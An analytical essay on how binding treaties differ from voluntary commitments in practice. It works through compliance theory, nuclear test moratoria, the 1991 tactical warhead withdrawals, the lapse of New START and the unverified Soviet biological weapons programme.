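# Binding Rules and Voluntary Commitments: What Arms Control, Export Controls, Research Oversight and AI Pledges Show

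## What makes a rule binding, and how to tell whether it changed anything

A binding rule is one that people or organizations have a legal duty to follow, even if no one checks compliance or punishes violations. Treaties in force, statutes and licensing requirements are binding. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, guideline or recommendation that creates no legal duty. Some agreements between governments are politically binding, meaning the signatories treat them as serious promises but not as law. International lawyers call binding rules "hard law" and most of the rest "soft law".

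Voluntary commitments are common where an activity is new or where states cannot agree on a treaty. Governments have made them about nuclear tests and arms-related exports, scientists about experiments on dangerous pathogens, and, since 2023, AI companies about the safety of their most capable models. Actors may ignore these promises when they gain by doing so. That possibility needs testing, because some promises without legal force have held for years and governments have deliberately broken treaties. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence that a rule changed anything, since the actor might have behaved the same way without it.

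### What "binding" covers

The word "binding" covers several properties, and a rule can have some of them without the others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the usual way of separating them, describing international agreements on three scales. Obligation means the actor has a legal duty, so others can bring legal claims and seek remedies after a breach. Precision means the rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means a third party, such as a court or an agency, has authority to interpret and apply the rule.

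A rule's legal force, its precision and the authority it gives to outside bodies vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, yet it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is vague, and the courts have made it effective by interpreting it. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West agreement on security and human rights, is moderately precise and expressly not law. Recommendations and guidelines are among the least binding. Even a legally binding rule can allow a party to leave. Most arms control treaties copy a clause from the 1963 treaty that lets a party withdraw if it itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A more precise rule also does not always restrain people more. For example, drivers who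 normally do 50 miles per hour will slow down more for "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether legal form improves it. Answering that question requires looking at three further properties. Verification is checking by someone other than the promiser that the promise is kept. The penalty is what a violator loses. A formal decision structure, which only some rules have, is a named body that can approve or refuse an action before it takes place, and whose decision the actor must obey. Drafters can combine these properties fairly freely. Guzman (2003) treats treaty form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate "design elements", each of which increases what a violator stands to lose.

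The table below roughly summarises five common types of instrument, though each type varies a lot. A funding condition is a rule that applies only to those who accept public money, who can lose that money if they break it. A licence is government permission for an export or activity that would otherwise be illegal.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Verification | Penalty | Decision in advance |
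|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | None | Varies | None | Rare | None | No |
| Public pledge | None | Often low | None | Rare | Reputation only | No |
| Funding condition | Only for recipients | Often high | To the funder | Reports to the funder | Loss of the money | Sometimes |
| Arms control treaty | High | Often high | Usually low | From none to on-site inspection | Retaliation by other parties | Rare |
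| Licensing law | High | High | To an agency and courts | Inspections, border checks | Fines, prison, loss of licence | Yes |

Some lawyers reject the idea that rules can be binding by degrees and insist that a rule either binds or does not. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) attributes the disagreement to the different positions of judges and negotiators. A judge deciding a case has to answer yes or no, while a negotiator drafting the rule can choose among many degrees of bindingness. The negotiator's choice is the one that matters here.

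### When breaking the rule pays

A motivated actor is a state, company or person who expects to gain by breaking the rule. A simple inequality describes the choice. The actor breaks the rule when

G > p × F + R

where G is the gain, p the chance that someone catches and punishes the violation, F the penalty and R the expected loss of reputation. Take a company that would earn $10 million from a shipment that a rule forbids. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented.

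| Rule | p | F | R | Expected cost | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Ships |
| Law with a small fine | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 3.3 | Ships |
| Licence | 0.8 | 15 | 3 | 15 | Holds back |

Turning the pledge into law raised the cost of a breach from 2 to 3.3, still far below 10. More inspectors would not make the small fine an effective deterrent, because even certain detection would raise the cost only to 4. With a 30 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed about $23 million. The licence works better partly because its penalty is heavier and partly because violations are easy to spot. A customs officer only has to ask for the licence, and nobody has to prove that the shipment did harm.

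Compliance depends as much on the gain from breaking a rule as on the rule itself. A company that would earn $1 million by breaking a rule keeps all three, including the pledge, and one that would earn $50 million breaks all three.

A state that breaks a rule may damage its reputation, face retaliation and lead other parties to stop complying as well. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, doubt that these consequences are enough to deter breaches even of formal treaties. Retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, so each injured party would rather let another do it, and outsiders often cannot tell who was at fault. They think even a total loss of reputation may not deter a breach.

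Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, describe a real case from research by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators switched to an equipment rule that required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which cost money and took up cargo space. Almost every owner complied. Ports could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the typical fine.

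The inequality ignores other actors' behaviour, which matters in an arms race or a commercial race. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back from something risky or go ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A goes ahead | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A does best to hold back too (3 against 2). If A expects B to go ahead, A does best to go ahead (1 against 0). So each side would hold back if a rule reliably bound the other. A bare promise from B does not have the same effect, because B is better off when A holds back, whatever B itself intends to do. B therefore has reason to make the promise whether or not it is sincere, and A learns nothing from it. A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

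If the payoff for going ahead alone rises from 2 to 4, the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Even a sincere promise from A is now useless, because B earns 4 by exploiting it and only 3 by matching it. A penalty of more than 1 point on each side for going ahead makes holding back the better choice in every case. Much of the scholarly argument about treaties is over which of these two situations is more common.

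### Why states comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments can refuse to sign treaties that do not suit them, and years of negotiation fit the text to the interests of the states it will bind. Officials then follow the treaty by routine, because they do not have time to weigh the costs and benefits of every decision afresh. When states do fall short, it is usually because the wording is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or the necessary social and economic changes take time. For example, a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent binds a government, but the gas comes from power stations and cars, which the government may lack the inspectors and money to control. Chayes and Chayes conclude that clearer texts and technical help do more good than sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

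Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's steady respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They present the tendency to comply as a working assumption that is useful to people who draft treaties. But one of their own examples fits that assumption poorly. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where their legality was arguable, and the United States did not react. The next one, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, was about 700 kilometres inside the border. This looks more like the Soviet Union deliberately testing what it could get away with than confusion over the treaty's wording.

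Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but deny that this is good news. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals, counts wrong notes at fifteen concerts, finds no more than in the next district, and concludes that rehearsals are pointless. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Likewise, states mostly choose to sign treaties they can keep. The important measure is therefore depth, the difference between what a rule requires and what the actor would otherwise do. The American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s had little depth. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

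Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper cuts should need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so a cheater has to face a longer return to high tariffs. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the relationship between depth and punishment holds generally in games where players can gain by cheating. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, but the punishment need not be fair or proportionate.

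Downs and colleagues' warning about inference is hard to answer, but their claim that deep agreements need enforcement has weaker support, since there are few deep agreements to examine. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s supports the claim. It set ambitious, legally binding limits on warships, and several signatories knowingly broke them. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. START, the 1991 treaty, is evidence against the claim, because it cut American and Soviet strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 percent with no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing and would have disarmed to some extent anyway. They may be right, but a theory becomes difficult to refute if its defenders can appeal to an unobservable alternative whenever a case goes against it. They also concede that technology,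 prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* draws on studies of private contracts to raise a further possibility, that outside coercion can crowd out the parties' own willingness to keep a bargain.

In practice, help and pressure are often used together. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes how the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with Russia, Ukraine and three other states that reported their own failure to comply in 1995. A committee with no power to punish worked with them on plans to return to compliance, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. But the fund paying for their switch away from the chemicals refused money for new projects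 until the committee had approved the plans, which was in effect a funding condition. All five were moving towards compliance by 1998, and Raustiala thinks the threat to the money was critical.

### Why negotiators choose non-binding forms

States often make agreements without legal force, even though legal force would add to the consequences of a breach. Guzman and Meyer point out that General Motors, by contrast, would hardly sign an unenforceable contract with its main suppliers. They give four reasons why states do this. First, some agreements only settle on a common standard, which everyone then has an interest in using, so enforcement adds nothing. Second, the parties may fear the damage from sanctions. A fine between companies moves money from one to the other, but retaliation between states leaves both worse off, so harsher sanctions increase the joint loss from each breach that still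 occurs. Third, states may doubt that today's rule will still be sensible later, and a leading state can revise soft law without reopening a treaty. Fourth, states let international courts and organisations issue interpretations that do not formally bind most governments but still shape what everyone expects of them, so a rule can grow without unanimous consent.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that softer forms are easier to achieve, intrude less on sovereignty and make compromise easier between parties who want different things. Companies and campaign groups can also take part in them directly. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise it, Abbott and Snidal's advice is to insist on hard law where cooperation is very valuable and cheating is both tempting and harmful to the other parties, which fits the inequality above.

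Making an agreement legally binding can also lead fewer countries to join or lead them to promise less. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), an essay by D. Bodansky, argues that effectiveness depends on ambition, participation and compliance together. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol partly because its emission targets were legally binding, and fewer countries would probably have offered targets under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord had it been a treaty. A hypothetical treaty that covers 40 percent of world emissions, requires a 20 percent cut and achieves 95 percent of that cut would lower world emissions by 7.6 percent. A pledge with the same target that covers 90 percent of emissions but achieves only half the cut would lower them by 9 percent.

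That arithmetic suits a problem in which every tonne counts the same. It works poorly when one violator can do most of the harm, as with a weapon or an engineered virus, because the actors who ignore the pledge are then likely to be the ones it was meant for. Even so, motivated rivals sometimes keep promises that are not legally binding. Guzman and Meyer cite SALT II, which the United States never ratified. President Reagan announced that the country would observe it as long as the Soviet Union did, and both did for several years. The terms were shallow, as Downs and colleagues complain, and each side could respond to a breach by committing the same breach.

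### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the rule itself caused. Raustiala shows that a rule can have high compliance and little effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at about what the industry wanted to catch, so whalers stayed within them and whale numbers crashed. Chayes and Chayes had used the same case as an example of full compliance, but evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data. In the 1990s, former Soviet republics fully met their obligations under many pollution treaties because their factories had closed.

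A demanding rule that many people break can change more than an easy one that everybody keeps. Most drivers exceed the speed limit but still go more slowly than they would without one. Los Angeles has failed federal air standards for decades, but the number of days a year it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999.

The selection effect is the error of crediting a rule for behaviour that its signatories would have shown anyway. Voluntary commitments are especially prone to it because the actors who sign are often those for whom signing requires little change. The simplest check is to compare behaviour before and after the rule. When Montana dropped its numerical daytime speed limit in the 1990s, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. But most of the fast drivers came from other states,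 perhaps because they had heard about the change, so the figures combine a change in habits with a change in who was on the road. The comparison can also miss effects that occur before a rule is in force. Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol as shallow partly because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, but producers who saw the treaty coming had reason to cut early.

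A second comparison is between actors under the rule and actors outside it. Suppose accidents fall from ten a year to six in laboratories under a new safety rule, and from ten to seven in similar laboratories outside it. The second group suggests that accidents would have fallen by three without the rule, so the rule prevented about one a year. This works only if the groups are alike, and laboratories that volunteer for a rule are probably more careful to begin with. Dangerous work may also move from covered laboratories to uncovered ones, which lowers the first group's count and raises the second's, making the rule look more effective than it is. Statistical studies of treaties and industry programmes try to correct for such differences between groups.

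Isolating the effect of legal form is harder still, because it would require holding everything else about an agreement constant and varying only whether it is law. The Carnegie Council essay calls this "next to impossible". The tanker case comes unusually close to a useful contrast, because the same industry flouted one rule and obeyed the other. Both rules were legally binding, but they differed in how easily an inspector could detect a breach and in the consequences for the owner.

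## Nuclear restraint by declaration: test moratoria and the 1991 warhead withdrawals

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain restricted nuclear testing twice within five years. In 1958 each stopped testing voluntarily after announcing that it would, and in 1963 they signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The governments and their rivalry were largely the same both times, so the two episodes allow a comparison of a declaration with a binding rule. The comparison is rough because the treaty allowed underground tests, which had also stopped in 1958.

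### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The 1958 test moratorium rested on separate declarations rather than a signed joint text. The Soviet Union declared a halt in March but withdrew it in the autumn because American and British tests had continued. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to withhold tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower reported that Soviet tests had continued after that date. The terms of his offer now allowed the United States to test again, but it held back, and the Soviet tests ended within days.

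In August 1959, the United States extended its one-year halt to nuclear testing until 31 December, and Britain did the same. Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union then announced it would not resume testing until another country did.

American officials who opposed the halt objected mainly that nobody could verify it. The State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a catalogue of government papers, lists a February 1959 letter in which John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed giving up tests that could not be reliably detected. It also lists a December telegram to McCone from the weapons physicist Harold Brown, who said that foolproof detection was impossible and that the country should resume testing. On 29 December Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the moratorium would lapse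 two days later. He considered the United States "free to resume" testing and promised only to give notice first. The United States nevertheless did not test for twenty months after the moratorium lapsed.

France had made no promise. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It exploded 57 devices that autumn, including a 50-megatonne bomb. Preparing a series of that size takes months, so the work must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating. The US Air Force had disbanded its atmospheric test group on 16 August. The United States conducted an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet one, but was not ready to resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

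The table gives the number of tests in each year. Published lists differ by a few.

| | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 79 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The three powers did pause testing, but the American and Soviet totals had more than doubled in 1958, as both sides hurried to finish tests before the pause began, and they rose again afterwards. Over the six years, the three powers carried out 417 tests, compared with the 330 they would have carried out at the 1957 rate. Testing was growing quickly in the 1950s, so these figures do not prove that the moratorium led to extra tests, but there is little sign that it prevented many.

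It is also hard to say who broke a promise. Eisenhower had publicly withdrawn the American promise, and the Soviet promise was to last only until another country tested, which France had done. Either side could leave the moratorium when it liked, and whichever prepared in secret got a head start, in this case about seven months of atmospheric testing.

### The treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as they do not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It set up no inspectorate. Open-air tests are easy to detect because they produce a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far from the site. Small underground explosions are much easier to confuse with earthquakes, and disagreement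 over how to detect them had blocked a complete ban. Eisenhower had suggested nearly the same limits at *The President's News Conference* (1960) of 11 February, two days before the first French test, when he proposed ending tests wherever they could "now be effectively controlled".

None of the three original parties tested in the atmosphere again, but all of them kept testing underground. By official count, the Soviet Union conducted 715 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1990. Only 219 were in the atmosphere, under water or in space, and nearly all of the other 496 took place underground after the treaty. The treaty required a large change to limit fallout, but it constrained weapons development only slightly because laboratories could get most of what they wanted from underground tests.

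This makes it difficult to attribute the treaty's success to its legal force. The moratorium had covered every kind of test, including those that governments most wanted to conduct and could most easily hide. Washington also corrected the weakness exposed in 1961 by setting up a programme in 1963 to keep the people and equipment for atmospheric testing ready, so that a rival who left the treaty would gain less of a lead. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. They are an imperfect comparison group because they were newer nuclear powers with less experience of testing underground, so they would have given up more by joining.

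### A public statement that created a legal duty

Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, over fallout from its nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In June 1973 the judges ordered France to avoid tests that caused fallout on the two countries' territory while the case was pending. France, which denied that the Court had jurisdiction, tested that summer and the next. In 1974 the French president and several ministers said publicly that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last.

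In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the ICJ held that unilateral declarations "may have the effect of creating legal obligations" if the state makes them publicly and intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the declaration or offer anything in return. Judges should read a statement narrowly where it limits a state's freedom of action. By this test, France's statements had created a legal duty to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The majority concluded that the dispute had disappeared, leaving nothing to decide.

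Four judges, including Onyeama and Dillard, objected in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that Australia's basic claim was for a ruling that atmospheric tests were illegal. *Word Made Law*, a law journal comment on the case, suggests that the majority may have preferred to avoid that question because the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable answer.

France kept its promise to stop atmospheric testing and tested underground until 1996. The judgment can hardly have caused the change, because France had already announced it. But it gave France another reason not to resume atmospheric tests, since doing so would now break the law as well as reverse its policy. A declaration binds a government only if the government intends to be bound, so one that wants to stay free can say so, as Eisenhower did in 1959.

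### The warhead withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

The best evidence for voluntary measures comes from the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for battlefields and naval combat, at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, bringing home those deployed abroad. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances", a condition that allowed it to put them back in a crisis.

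Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, take tactical weapons off surface ships and multipurpose submarines, and move air defence warheads into central storage. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, confirmed all this and added that Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons and half of its air defence warheads, and halve its stock of airborne tactical weapons. These pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear threats, describes them as politically binding and impossible to verify, and estimates that they took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest nuclear reductions up to that time.

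According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991. It finished the promised withdrawals in 1992, and by the mid-1990s its tactical stockpile was below 1,000. In 2003 it finished the promised destruction of weapons, including about 2,000 artillery shells and short-range missile warheads.

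Bush worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up. The country ceased to exist on 25 December 1991, 89 days after his speech. START, the treaty on long-range weapons signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. A treaty on artillery shells would have needed agreed definitions, counts and inspections, and the Soviet Union would have dissolved before anyone could ratify it. Sokov and Potter note in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that presidents can take steps like Bush's without the approval of a legislature. Koch recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Bush contacted European leaders too late for detailed discussion. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised on 21 December to send the Soviet tactical weapons on their soil to Russia by July 1992, and all three did.

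Much less is known about what happened to the warheads inside Russia. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ran from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a gap almost twice as large as the whole American deployment overseas. Russia never published a starting figure or let anyone count. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not disclosed its progress in destroying artillery shells, mines and air defence warheads. Two years later a Russian general, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, claimed cuts of 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in missile defence troops and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. Those figures are close to what Yeltsin had promised, but nobody outside Russia can check them, and without a starting total they don't show how many warheads remain. By 2017 the State Department no longer raised the issue in its compliance report. In 2023 President Putin announced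 that Russia had moved tactical weapons into Belarus, which reversed part of the consolidation on Russian soil.

Both governments might have withdrawn many of these weapons anyway, so the selection effect is a serious worry here. Moscow had its own reasons to pull warheads out of republics that were about to secede, and Washington had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved. Gorbachev's quick and closely matching reply suggests that Bush's announcement at least changed the timing, which Bush cared about most.

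### A test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States and China signed but never ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

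Even so, testing almost stopped. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the three had signed the treaty. According to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, the treaty has 188 signatories and no state is openly violating it. Its monitoring network already works better than the negotiators had expected, but states will have no right to on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

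The lack of inspections has become a practical problem. In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Data from the treaty's network and other seismic stations are inconclusive, and a short-notice visit might have settled the matter. Kimball supports a 2023 proposal by Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to experiments that are supposed to stop short of a chain reaction. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal nuclear site visits with China, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

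The most public challenge to the moratorium came at the end of October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what the order meant. It could have referred to missiles. In an earlier speech, given in September and also titled *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball said the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. According to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT, the Russian foreign ministry called the order a direct threat to the moratorium and said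 Russia was still observing it.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would stay within the limits, so for the treaty's last three years the caps depended on promises that inspectors could not check.

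Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. In July, the Russian ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington was not yet speaking of directly increasing its warhead numbers but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and convert some aircraft back to a nuclear role, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a report for a Russian state outlet. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so either side could exceed the old cap somewhat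 before the other was sure of it.

In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no limits. Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Why some declarations lasted

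The first moratorium collapsed even though tests were easy to detect. The Soviet government announced its tests beforehand, and nobody could miss a 50-megatonne explosion. Visibility deters an actor that needs secrecy or fears the response, and in 1961 the Soviet Union did neither. The warhead withdrawals largely held, and neither government badly wanted the weapons back. The United States kept its pledge in full and Russia apparently kept much of its own, although almost nothing on the Russian side was visible.

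What a country would gain by breaking the promise explains more of the pattern. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and has the data and computers to study its warheads without further testing. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up. North Korea had almost everything to learn from testing, and it tested even though seismometers around the world were certain to record it.

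China fits this explanation less well. It has tested only about 45 times and is expanding its arsenal, so it should have more to gain from testing than the United States does. Yet apart from the disputed 2020 event, there is no public sign that it has tested since 1996. One plausible reason is that a Chinese test would free the United States and Russia to test as well, and China would rather nobody did. If so, the moratorium depends on each government believing that the others are still observing it. Unresolved accusations about low-yield tests weaken that belief even if they are false.

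## Biological and chemical weapons: a ban without inspectors and a ban with them

Seismometers can pick up a nuclear test on the other side of the world, but biological and chemical weapons plants are harder to detect because they can look much like plants that make vaccines or pesticides. Two legally binding treaties ban these weapons outright, and states have broken both. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which followed in 1993, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to inspect its members.

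The older Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states own them. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators of the 1993 treaty and then worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that these reservations largely reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. The protocol also had no system for verifying compliance. Italy ratified it in 1928 without reservations and later used chemical weapons against Ethiopia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*. Iraq, another party, used them heavily against Iran in the 1980s.

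### The Soviet programme

The biological convention bans its parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological weapons, or helping anyone else get them. They must destroy any they have and prohibit such weapons within their own borders. They may still work with dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, in types and amounts that fit those purposes. A laboratory's legality can therefore depend on its owners' intentions, which an outsider cannot see.

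A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The convention has four permanent staff, based in Geneva, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

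The treaty required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union, which would have had to give up much more, signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes and factories that also made real vaccines and medicines. According to former officials, Biopreparat eventually employed 30,000 people or more, and the whole programme, including the military laboratories, employed about 60,000.

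The civilian cover gave the institutes an innocent reason to hire biologists and buy equipment. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and much of it took place in closed towns and military compounds that foreigners could not enter. No treaty body had the right to visit the sites or even ask for a list of them.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned that account in 1980 but had no way to check it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, was able to take a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

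Defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989. American and British officials confronted Moscow with what he told them and won permission to visit four sites in January 1991. The Soviets had cleaned up the sites beforehand and denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident, admitted that the military had caused it and ordered an end to the offensive programme. Russia agreed that year to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

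For nearly two decades, the Soviet Union had almost no chance of being caught and punished, so in the inequality set out earlier, the legal duty added almost nothing to the expected penalty for cheating. Without inspections, Soviet scientists could also believe that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

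### The inspection protocol that failed

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification to the convention. The draft under negotiation in 2001 ran to about 200 pages. It would have created an inspection body and required states to declare their biological defence work and certain other laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated suspected breaches anywhere.

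The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would not show whether research was legitimate or part of an illegal programme, but would expose defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken national controls on exports to suspect countries.

An example with invented figures shows the force of the American argument about detection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 declared laboratories hide illegal work. A visit raises suspicion at half of those 10, but also at 5 percent of the 990 innocent ones. Inspectors would flag about 55 laboratories, only 5 of them guilty. About 50 innocent laboratories would have to defend themselves, and the other 5 guilty ones could point to a clean report.

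Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the protocol could be useful without catching every cheat. A government that feared visits would have to move illegal work out of its declared laboratories, spending money and giving up the kind of civilian cover that Biopreparat had relied on. If anyone then discovered an undeclared site, the failure to declare it would itself be a breach, and no one would have to prove intent. Some supporters conceded that years of bargaining had weakened the text. China, Iran and others also had objections, but the United States ended the talks.

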